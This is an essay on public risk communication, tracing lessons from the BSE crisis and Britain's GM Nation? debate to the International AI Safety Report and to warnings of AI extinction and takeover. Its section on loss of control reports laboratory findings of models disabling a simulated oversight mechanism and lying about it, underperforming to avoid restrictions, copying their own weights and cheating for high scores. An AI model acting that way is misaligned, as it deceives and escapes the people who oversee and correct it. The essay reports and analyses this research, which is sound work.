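A judge, Lord Phillips, led an inquiry that reported in October 2000 after 30 months. It cleared the government of lying, finding that ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote. It judged most of their precautions sensible, though some came late and slaughterhouses did not always carry them out properly. It blamed the government's preoccupation with preventing an overreaction, and concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake because people felt betrayed when they learned that the risk was real.

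Phillips also found that the wish to reassure the public had affected the scientific advice. The Independent quotes the inquiry's recommendation that advisory committees should not soften their assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public, as they had repeatedly done. It also quotes the principle that "Uncertainty can justify action". Many of those involved could see that the danger existed but felt deep down that it would never happen. In a Commons debate a few months later, reported in Hansard (2001), one speaker said that the government had not trusted the public to understand risk and uncertainty. The speaker described the aim of its policy as "sedation", a word taken from Phillips.

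The BSE case also shows a weakness in the rule on working with other credible sources. Ministers and the Chief Medical Officer gave much the same message, that beef was safe, and a doctor's authority made it more persuasive. That would have been an advantage if beef had been safe, but the evidence was thin, and the spokesmen's agreement made the evidence look stronger than it was.

Officials could have given a more honest message from the start, because Southwood had already written it. In 1989 they could have said that human infection was unlikely, but that the evidence was mostly a comparison with sheep. They could have added that the government was removing the riskiest organs in case the comparison failed, and that infections in other species would be a reason to reconsider. People would then have known how to interpret the cat's infection.

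This lesson calls for caution, because officials had to speak before they knew the answer, and a louder warning would have cost farmers a great deal of money if BSE had turned out to be harmless to people. Reassurance that proves correct rarely leads to an inquiry, so famous cases make reassurance look more dangerous than it is. No one can say how much of the lost trust was due to the reassurance and how much to the deaths, the patchy enforcement or the feeding of animal remains to cattle, which many people found disgusting. Candour might also have lowered trust, a possibility that researchers have since tested in experiments on admitting uncertainty. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that officials risk their own credibility when they say "safe" after their advisers said "very unlikely, but serious if we are wrong", and that they could avoid this risk by passing on the advisers'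 whole sentence.

### From beef to crops

After BSE, official bodies in Britain turned against the deficit model. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the BSE crisis as a turning point in how people viewed British science policy. In 2000 a House of Lords committee reported a crisis of trust and called for more openness, and other reports urged scientists and policymakers to talk with the people affected. The government set up a Food Standards Agency, which Just Food reported was meant to give the independent and straightforward advice that had been missing.

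Genetically modified (GM) crops became the test of this new approach. BSE probably made official assurances about GM food less convincing, but the timing suggests it wasn't the only reason for the opposition. The first GM products, a tomato paste and a cheese, reached the shops in the mid-1990s without much controversy, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Feelings changed after North American soya began to arrive with modified and conventional beans mixed together, so that shoppers could no longer choose. In Sandman's terms, a voluntary risk had become a coerced one. MORI polls found 50 per cent of people opposed to GM food in December 1996, nine months after Dorrell's statement, and 58 per cent in June 1998. The rise is uncertain because campaign groups commissioned both polls, and MORI did one by telephone and the other face to face.

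In 1998 the government began growing GM crops on ordinary farms to see how they affected wildlife, and protesters attacked the fields. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body whose members disagreed about GM farming, recommended in 2001 that the government hold a wide public debate before deciding whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. The minister responsible, Margaret Beckett, agreed in July 2002. She promised a "genuine, balanced discussion" and said that the government would listen. There would also be a review of the science and a study of the economics.

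### How GM Nation? worked

The debate, called *GM Nation?*, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. An independent steering board led by Malcolm Grant, with members from both sides of the argument, oversaw it, and a government agency did most of the organising. The budget was £500,000, less than a penny for each person in the country. Many critics thought this was too little, but the government disagreed.

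The board began well by finding out how ordinary people thought about GM crops before anyone wrote the questions. In November 2002 it held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for members of the public who were not already involved in the issue. Participants raised choice, trust, uncertainty and the need for information, and the organisers used these themes to shape the debate. This was closer to what Covello means by listening than EPA's approach in Tacoma, where the agency drew up the options before asking residents about them.

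The main debate had two very different kinds of participant.

| | Open debate | Recruited groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Anyone who wished to | People chosen to reflect the population, without much prior involvement in GM issues |
| Number | About 20,000 at meetings | 77 people in ten groups |
| What they did | Attended one of six large launch meetings, about 40 regional ones or more than 600 local ones | Met twice, two weeks apart, and in between read about GM crops and kept diaries |
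| How they gave views | About 36,500 feedback forms from meetings and the website, plus letters and emails | Recorded discussions, and the same form filled in at the start of each meeting |

The board called the 77 people the "narrow-but-deep" groups and hoped to learn from them whether people who came to meetings thought like everyone else.

### The self-selected and the recruited

In September 2003 the board reported that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, that few wanted farmers to grow them commercially soon, and that many distrusted both the government and the companies. The answers on the forms were far more hostile than "uneasy" suggests. According to a column in The Independent, 54 per cent never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and Just Food reported that 86 per cent of participants did not want to eat GM food.

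The recruited groups were less certain, and few of their members held a fixed position. They also opposed growing the crops soon, but they wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban. They were more willing to see possible benefits, such as cheaper medicines.

MORI provided a better check by interviewing 1,363 people across Great Britain between July and September, in a survey for the University of East Anglia that the debate's evaluators had commissioned. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent were neither. The question was worded differently from the one behind the 54 per cent figure, so one result can't simply be subtracted from the other. But the survey also repeated attitude questions from the debate's feedback form, and Rowe and colleagues found that people who had joined the debate tended to be more negative than the public.

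People who spend an evening discussing GM crops usually have strong feelings about them. This is the problem of self-selection, and adding more volunteers of the same kind does not correct it. As a result, 36,500 forms can give a worse estimate of national opinion than 1,363 interviews with a sample chosen to match the population.

Although its volunteers exaggerated outright opposition to GM food, the open debate did reflect real public unease and distrust of the government. In the MORI survey, 85 per cent of people thought that too little was known about the long-term effects of GM food on health, and 79 per cent wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. Only 19 per cent were confident that the government regulated it adequately, while 55 per cent were not. An official who dismissed the debate as the work of activists would have missed these concerns.

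The board's most quoted finding was that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with GM issues. If true, this would count against the deficit model, since learning more would make people more worried. The best evidence came from the recruited groups. After two weeks they were more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine, but also more concerned about the risks and deeply unsure about long-term effects on health.

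In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend questioned whether these groups could serve as a check on the open debate, and the organisers then rightly played down the claim that they could. Even in a perfectly random sample of 77 people, a result near 50 per cent could easily be off by 11 points in either direction. There was also no similar group that skipped the discussions, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning about GM crops rather than from the newspapers that summer or from being asked twice.

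MORI's other polls from the same year make the finding harder to extend to the whole country. Opposition to GM food fell from 56 per cent in February to 46 per cent in late June and 36 per cent in the survey after the debate. Support barely moved, and the share neither for nor against rose from 25 to 39 per cent. The last survey had a longer questionnaire, and earlier questions may have influenced the answers, but these results are not what one would expect if attitudes across the country were hardening. Most people had taken no part in the debate, so the small groups may really have become more worried while everyone else lost interest.

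### The evaluation

Tom Horlick-Jones, Gene Rowe, Nick Pidgeon and their colleagues were the debate's official evaluators. They wrote to offer their services in August 2002 and worked without payment, because the steering board had no money for an evaluation. Grant later said that the government had shown no enthusiasm for doing one itself. The team received the board's final list of objectives only after the first workshop.

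That list of objectives gave the evaluators little help. One objective was to run an "innovative" programme, which nobody could measure, and another was to provide the government with a report, which required only that the board write one. The evaluators therefore used two further standards. They asked participants what had been good and bad about the meetings, and they adapted published criteria that Rowe had helped to write. These included whether participants were representative, became involved early and had enough time and information, and whether their views affected policy. Members of the team observed meetings, handed out questionnaires, interviewed organisers and followed the press.

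People who attended the early workshops and the large launch meetings generally enjoyed them and thought the organisers ran them fairly and competently. But the participants as a whole were not representative, there was too little time, and the debate had little influence on what the government did. Horlick-Jones's team also concluded that the debate had failed to engage most people who were not already interested, and that opposition in the country was probably lower than the results suggested. In their main account of the evaluation, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues call the debate innovative but seriously flawed. In a later book they judged it more favourably, crediting it with widespread interest and considered discussion.

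Six weeks was a short time for hundreds of meetings, many of them run by local volunteers. The debate also closed three days before the government's science panel published its review, and the results of the farm trials did not appear until October. Beckett's terms of reference had promised participants comprehensive information on the science and economics, but they received a booklet and a video of farmers, scientists and consumers talking, which most meetings seem to have ignored.

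*GM Nation?* did poorly by Covello's planning rule. Its objective was vague, and it was evaluated only because some academics offered to do it for free.

### The decision of 2004

On 9 March 2004 Beckett told Parliament that there was no scientific case for a complete ban on GM crops. The government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize for animal feed, under conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape as grown in the trials. These choices followed the trial results, in which the GM maize had been better for wildlife than conventional maize, while the GM beet and rape had been worse than their conventional equivalents.

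The decision went against the feedback forms, on which most respondents had said that GM crops should never be grown. Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the debate had influenced the policy. Within weeks, Bayer, the company behind the maize, gave it up, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers ended up growing no commercial GM crops, which is roughly what the participants had asked for, but it is hard to credit the debate with that outcome.

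Many participants had suspected from the beginning that their views would not count. Grant recalled, in an Open University recording, that people around the country asked him whether the debate was a smokescreen for a decision already made. He had pressed Beckett to say how the government would use the results, and she promised that it would take them into account. It is almost impossible to check whether the government kept that promise, because a minister can consider a view and then reject it.

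It is not clear that the debate should have had more influence on the government. Grant insisted that it was never a referendum, and a government that followed the responses on the forms would have let the people who cared most decide for everyone who had stayed at home. Levidow (2022) notes the worry that such exercises may subvert wider democratic processes, but also asks why anyone should assume that a state-sponsored debate is meant to promote democracy. Pidgeon (2004) warned against confusing stakeholders with the public. Covello's advice to include every party with a stake encourages this confusion, because campaigners and seed companies have stakes and turn up, while people with a mild interest mostly don't. Recruiting participants, as the organisers of citizens' panels on AI do, deals with this problem but doesn't settle how much influence the participants should have.

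It is also uncertain how much harm the disappointment did. In 2002, 20 per cent of people were confident in the government's regulation of GM food, and 19 per cent were just after the debate, but the share who actively lacked confidence rose from 41 to 55 per cent. The 2002 figures come from only 296 people, and the later survey finished six months before Beckett's decision, so it can't show how people reacted to it. The debate does not seem to have put people off being asked for their views. In the later survey, 45 per cent said they would like to be personally consulted on decisions about GM food, up from 27 per cent.

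Beckett could have been much clearer without giving up any power. Under EU law at the time, a government could refuse a GM crop on evidence that it endangered health or the environment, but not because of public unease alone. Ministers therefore could not lawfully refuse a crop because people at a village hall meeting objected that GM crops interfered with nature. They could have told people this before the first meeting, and asked instead about matters that were still open, such as labelling, the distance between GM and ordinary fields, and who should pay if one contaminated the other.

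## The International AI Safety Report and the effect of admitting uncertainty

British ministers repeated the reassuring part of their advisers' conclusion about BSE and left out the warning. The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to give governments both the reassurance and the warnings while the science is still unsettled. It grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned it, according to a press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025, two short updates followed in October and November, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

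The International AI Safety Report follows two of the EPA rules fairly closely, on being open about uncertainty and on working with other credible sources, though nothing suggests that it was written with those rules in mind.

### Who writes it and how they handle disagreement

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people write the text, and outside specialists review the early drafts. A panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN, then comments on the whole draft. Senior academics, campaign groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI comment too. The writers can reject any of this advice. Governments therefore have less control over the text than over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC),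 which they approve line by line. Governments can still withhold their support, and the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

The contributors disagree about the worst cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Another senior adviser, Arvind Narayanan, and one of the writers, Sayash Kapoor, have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive slowly. Covello feared public disagreement between credible sources, and a joint report keeps some of that disagreement inside one document. But the report may then include only what everybody can accept, making thin evidence look strong, as happened when ministers and doctors agreed that beef was safe.

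The 2026 edition mostly avoids this by setting opposing views side by side. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find extinction plausible (citing six works) and that others find it implausible (citing four). They don't say how many experts are on each side or which side has the better evidence. They treat the pace of progress the same way. They consider it plausible that AI progress will stall before 2030, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, and they include four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but they don't say in the summary which outcome is most likely.

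The report also has no scale for grading its findings. IPCC authors rate the amount of evidence and how much experts agree, then combine the two into a level of confidence from very low to very high. Bengio's team relies on ordinary phrases such as "remains uncertain" and describes the gaps in the evidence for each risk. An asterisk marks references from AI companies, and preprints with at least half their authors working for such companies. This is a useful warning about who produced the evidence, but it isn't a measure of how good the evidence is.

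Grading would be hard, partly because the underlying research rarely includes estimates of its uncertainty. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools, a much better understood problem than loss of control. In 75 per cent of cases, the researchers had not estimated how much their results might vary. When a source does grade its judgement, the report can repeat the grade. The October 2025 update quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which predicted that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, and which defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95 to 100 per cent.

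### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way. People would also have to deploy the systems somewhere that gave them the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or an electricity grid.

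These three conditions help to explain why experts' estimates differ so much. Suppose, with invented figures, that one expert gives each condition a 20 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and another gives each 60 per cent. Their overall estimates are 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. A threefold difference on each condition becomes a 27-fold difference overall, although neither expert holds an extreme view about any single condition.

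Most of the evidence about loss of control comes from laboratories. When researchers told some models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored worse than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they tended to lose track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

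That conclusion rests on evidence published before December 2025 and soon became dated. By September 2026 Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy, its skill at cyberattacks and its ability to speed up AI research. The conclusion was also less secure than it sounded from the start, because it relied largely on tests. The next sentence of the executive summary warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected, but readers have to connect the two sentences themselves. A graded finding would have made the connection, perhaps by saying that current systems probably lacked the capabilities but that confidence in this had fallen because the tests had become less reliable.

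Extinction appears in the chapter on loss of control but not in the summary's paragraph about it. Busy policymakers often read only the summary.

### Leahy's objection

The October 2025 update had contained much less about the most serious risks. When Bengio announced it online, Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, praised the effort that goes into such reports but objected to the "complete absence (even downplay) of discussion of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control".

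Leahy was right that the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. He was nearly right about loss of control, which gets one sentence in a short section on monitoring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write there that if systems behave differently under test, that could raise the risk of people losing control of them after deployment. They then stress that the evidence comes mainly from laboratories and theoretical models.

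Bengio and his co-authors do not seem to have answered Leahy directly. Their foreword is a partial defence, because it limits the update to areas where a lot had changed since January, and the first edition had already covered loss of control. But the update also has a section on jobs, which mainly found that overall employment and wages had changed little, so a subject evidently did not need dramatic news to be included.

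Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), which the team published on the same day, has a similar emphasis. It discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks in some detail. It also says that models' awareness of being tested may make them harder to monitor and oversee, but does not say what might happen if oversight failed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November, dealt with safeguards. In its foreword, Bengio (2025) acknowledged that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

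A report like this has reason for restraint because it needs the goodwill of many governments, and an official who thinks extinction is science fiction may stop reading when the word appears. But officials who read only the updates could reasonably have concluded that the experts had stopped worrying about extinction. Covello's honesty rule supports Leahy's complaint, since it tells communicators to disclose worst cases and label them as such. The 2026 edition did so four months later, at least in the body of the text, though the chapter on loss of control still does not use the word "superintelligence". It is unknown whether Leahy's complaint had anything to do with the change.

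Bengio deals with the problem partly by speaking in two roles. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he presented the report's findings as its chair, then spoke as a researcher about matters on which the report takes no position, arguing that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. When asked whether anyone would work out how to make AI reliably do what people intend before AI transforms society, he replied, "I really don't know." This keeps his opinions separate from the report's synthesis, although a newspaper reader may not notice which role he is speaking in.

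### How far apart the forecasts are

Experts also disagree about when AI will become powerful enough for these questions to be urgent. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting other events. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

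The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects far faster progress. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the group said that its model and evidence had improved and that its authors felt somewhat more confident.

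The two groups' dates are about 20 years apart, partly because they forecast different milestones. The automated coder concerns only software engineering, whereas the institute asked about every mainly non-physical occupation. The choice of forecasters may explain some of the remaining gap. The project's small team works full time on scenarios of rapid progress, which gives it detailed knowledge of the evidence and perhaps a stake in those scenarios. The institute's panel is broader, but its median doesn't show how much the members disagree. Neither group has a long record of forecasting this kind of event, because nothing like it has happened.

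A legislator who reads only one of these forecasts may think there are a couple of years to prepare or a couple of decades, depending on which one it is. Publishing both is more honest, but it also reveals how little the experts agree on, and officials often fear that revealing this will make the public trust them less.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, whose earlier work on how people rate risks had influenced the EPA rules, tested this fear in *Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment* (1995). They ran three experiments in Eugene, Oregon, with between 180 and 272 people each. Each participant read an invented news story about an environmental hazard, in which a government agency gave either a single estimate of the risk or a range, sometimes with a graphic. To some readers, a range seemed to show that the agency was both honest and incompetent.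 But whether the story gave a range mattered less than readers' general attitudes to risk, and many readers were not used to the idea that scientists could be uncertain about a risk. Readers also found an estimate of one in a million less credible than an estimate of one in a thousand.

The mixed reaction makes sense because a range reveals a weakness as well as the agency's willingness to admit it. Covello's honesty rule focuses on that willingness. But these were small studies in one university town, and the participants had no stake in the hazard.

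The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden (later an informal reviewer of the 2026 AI report) and colleagues. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, mostly because of the verbal warnings. This may be because a range shows how large the uncertainty is, whereas a vague phrase leaves readers to guess.

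If this result carries over to AI, the International AI Safety Report mostly uses the worse format, since it tends to describe uncertainty in words. But the result may not carry over. Statisticians know roughly how far off an immigration estimate might be, and they agree on how to calculate it, whereas the chance of losing control of AI is uncertain mainly because experts disagree about how the world works. Readers may accept a margin of error more easily than disagreement among experts, which the experiments did not test.

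#### Warnings about health chatbots

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied what happens when people learn more about the faults of chatbots that answer medical questions. They recruited 500 American adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group saw only the short disclaimer that many products carry, "AI can make mistakes". The other four first went through a set of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general chatbot risks or risks specific to health, and half of these groups also learned why the technology goes wrong, for instance because a chatbot generates its answers from probabilities. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations about subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

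The cards lowered trust in chatbots as a source of health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). A randomly chosen person who saw the cards would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who did not about 62 per cent of the time. The cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones. Explaining the technology may also have lowered trust a little, but that result could have been due to chance.

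People did not become more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their average confidence score was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But people who knew more about AI were more confident after seeing the cards, while those who don't enjoy thinking hard were less confident. The warnings also shifted people's preferences towards ordinary web searches for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship, where they still preferred a chatbot.

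Zhou and colleagues measured trust in the chatbots and did not ask participants what they thought of the people who wrote the warnings, so the result does not prove that candour destroys trust. An AI company would probably disagree, but a public-health agency that issued such cards might count the fall in trust as a success, especially since the people who understood the technology least had trusted it most.

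The comparison group also saw the short disclaimer, so the study can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself. The groups with cards also spent longer thinking about risks and had to rate the importance of each one, which may have led them to answer more cautiously a few minutes later. The practical difficulty is the same as with radon, where people absorbed the information but didn't always know what to do with it.

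### One forecast in four forms

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Axios explained that such a figure can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside the company can't tell from the figure what evidence is behind it, and they compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of disaster.

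This missing information is the strength of knowledge, a judgement of how good the evidence for a probability is, stated alongside the probability. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from the confidence placed in it. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow and such predictions have come true 19 times out of 20, the forecaster can be 95 per cent confident in the prediction. That figure describes the forecasting method and its record rather than tomorrow's weather, and forecasts of extinction have no such record.

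Attaching a second number to an AI forecast is therefore difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate their confidence in part of an argument that an AI system could not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent sure of that part, they needed to be 99.3 per cent sure of each of its seven components, because 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. They doubted anyone could be that sure about components that involve the future.

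Risk analysts often express this second judgement in words. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a probability as a range and then calling the knowledge behind it strong, moderate or weak, using criteria that Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed in 2009. Knowledge is weak if, for example, there are few reliable data, the assumptions are great simplifications, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. Knowledge about loss of control is weak by most of these criteria. The 2026 report says that detailed models of how it would happen are lacking, and that there is too little evidence to tell how today's systems bear on the future risk.

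The table below expresses one forecast, the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, in four forms. The range is invented for the example, though its upper end matches Hinton's. The 1 per cent represents the estimate of a sceptic who does not want to say zero.

| Form | Statement | What it tells a reader | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | "The chance is 10 per cent." | The rough size of the risk, a little less than that of tossing three heads in a row | That it is a personal judgement, and that other experts give very different figures |
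| Range | "The chance is between 1 and 20 per cent." | That there is doubt, and how much | Whether the doubt comes from poor data or from a dispute between experts |
| Verbal label | "Extinction is highly unlikely." | That it probably will not happen | How unlikely it is, and that even a small chance of it matters a great deal |
| Range with strength of knowledge | "The chance is between 1 and 20 per cent, but the knowledge behind this is weak. Nothing similar has happened, most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, and experts disagree about what future AI will be able to do." | How far to rely on the figures, and why | Who chose the range, and what anyone should do about it |

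The verbal label is the most misleading of the four. British intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" for chances of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, so by their standard the phrase correctly describes Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates. A reader who doesn't know the standard will probably find the phrase reassuring, much as the public did when ministers quoted "most unlikely" about BSE. The IPCC's similar-sounding "very unlikely" means 10 per cent or less. A communicator who uses such labels should print the numbers beside them, as the National Cyber Security Centre does.

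The plain range avoids false precision, but its top is 20 times its bottom, so an advocate of strict regulation can quote 20 per cent and an opponent 1 per cent, both accurately. The fourth version doesn't prevent this, but it makes both look selective because it includes a statement that the evidence cannot show which end is closer to the truth.

Readers may take "weak knowledge" in the statement to mean "small risk", but poor evidence means the danger could be larger than the estimate as well as smaller. The rating also does not mean that the assessors did a bad job. Wilson and colleagues point out that careful work on scarce data can be better than careless work on plentiful data and still be rated weak. The statement is also long, and headline writers will be tempted to keep only the 20 per cent.

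Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists that probabilities accompanied by strength of knowledge are more informative and trustworthy than probabilities with other kinds of caveat, but they also call for more research into how the public understands risk. Van der Bles's result gives some reason to expect that the numerical range would do little harm to trust, but also some reason to worry about the verbal half of the statement. Covello's advice to pretest messages applies here, and a test would be cheap. It would need to ask readers how large they think the risk is as well as whether they trust the source, because a version that people trust but misunderstand would be no improvement.

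Communicators can also say in advance what evidence would change their estimate, which British officials failed to do over BSE. For loss of control, the estimate might rise if an AI system evaded its overseers for weeks outside a laboratory, or fall if better tests repeatedly showed no tendency to evade them.

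## Warnings of human extinction

The honesty rule requires communicators to disclose worst cases without exaggerating them. This is hard for human extinction, because experts disagree so much about its likelihood that a warning one expert considers accurate will seem exaggerated to another.

### Three warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning. The signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors at Chinese universities. The leaders of Meta did not sign.

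The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains no probability, date or policy. This made it easy to sign, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both want governments to treat it as a priority. It also suited the organisers' purpose. They explained in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took those risks seriously. In Covello's terms, this was a joint statement by credible sources. Unlike the ministers and doctors who agreed that beef was safe, the signatories agreed that the risk should be a priority without agreeing on how large it was.

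The press release was less careful, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the scientists had not compared the size of the two dangers. A survey of AI researchers from the same year is a better guide to what the field thought. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the survey's question about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

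Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left much less room for disagreement in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

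Yudkowsky and Soares admit uncertainty only about some things. As Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate "hard calls" from "easy calls". Nobody can predict how each molecule in a melting ice cube will move, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. They treat the exact course of events as a hard call and the loss of control over a superintelligence as an easy one. But people have watched ice melt many times, and physicists know why it does, whereas nobody has ever seen a superintelligence. Other experts dispute the prediction that people would lose control of one.

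Their claim is also conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a person who doubts that this will happen soon can accept the claim and still expect humanity to survive the century. Not everyone who recommended the book agreed with it. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the US Defense Department's AI centre. Shanahan was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, but thought it prudent to guard against the worst case.

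#### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, in September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He was speaking for himself in Toronto. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as much success as one person fighting the US military. He thought it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die.

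In 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, so any figure was somebody's opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if the industry built AI as quickly and easily as it could. He hoped the actual chance was much lower, because the industry would not go that fast, but still called it exceptionally high.

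Two months earlier, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) had given more precise estimates, which it described as subjective, putting the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that, in an interview after the lectures, the host summarised his view as a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The coin flip assumes the fastest possible development, the 15 per cent takes account of what people are likely to do, and the one in three is about whether such a system will exist, not whether it will take over. Infobae also reports that since September he had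 raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, while stressing that the data were poor.

Christiano said he had changed his mind partly because of a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year. He also thought AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the whole previous decade. He argued that AI research is similar enough to mathematics to speed up in the same way, although BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that he called it "messier" and more dependent on computing power. This is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but weaker evidence that it would try to take over. For the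 latter claim, Christiano relied mainly on the way companies train AI to seek high scores, and on cases in which it had cheated to get them.

Of the three warnings, Christiano's comes closest to stating both the probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it. But an audience can easily forget the conditions attached to a number. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours introduced the recorded lectures, he first put the risk at perhaps 50 per cent if no significant additional precautions were taken. Soon afterwards he spoke of driving it "down from 50%", as though 50 per cent were Christiano's estimate for the world as it is.

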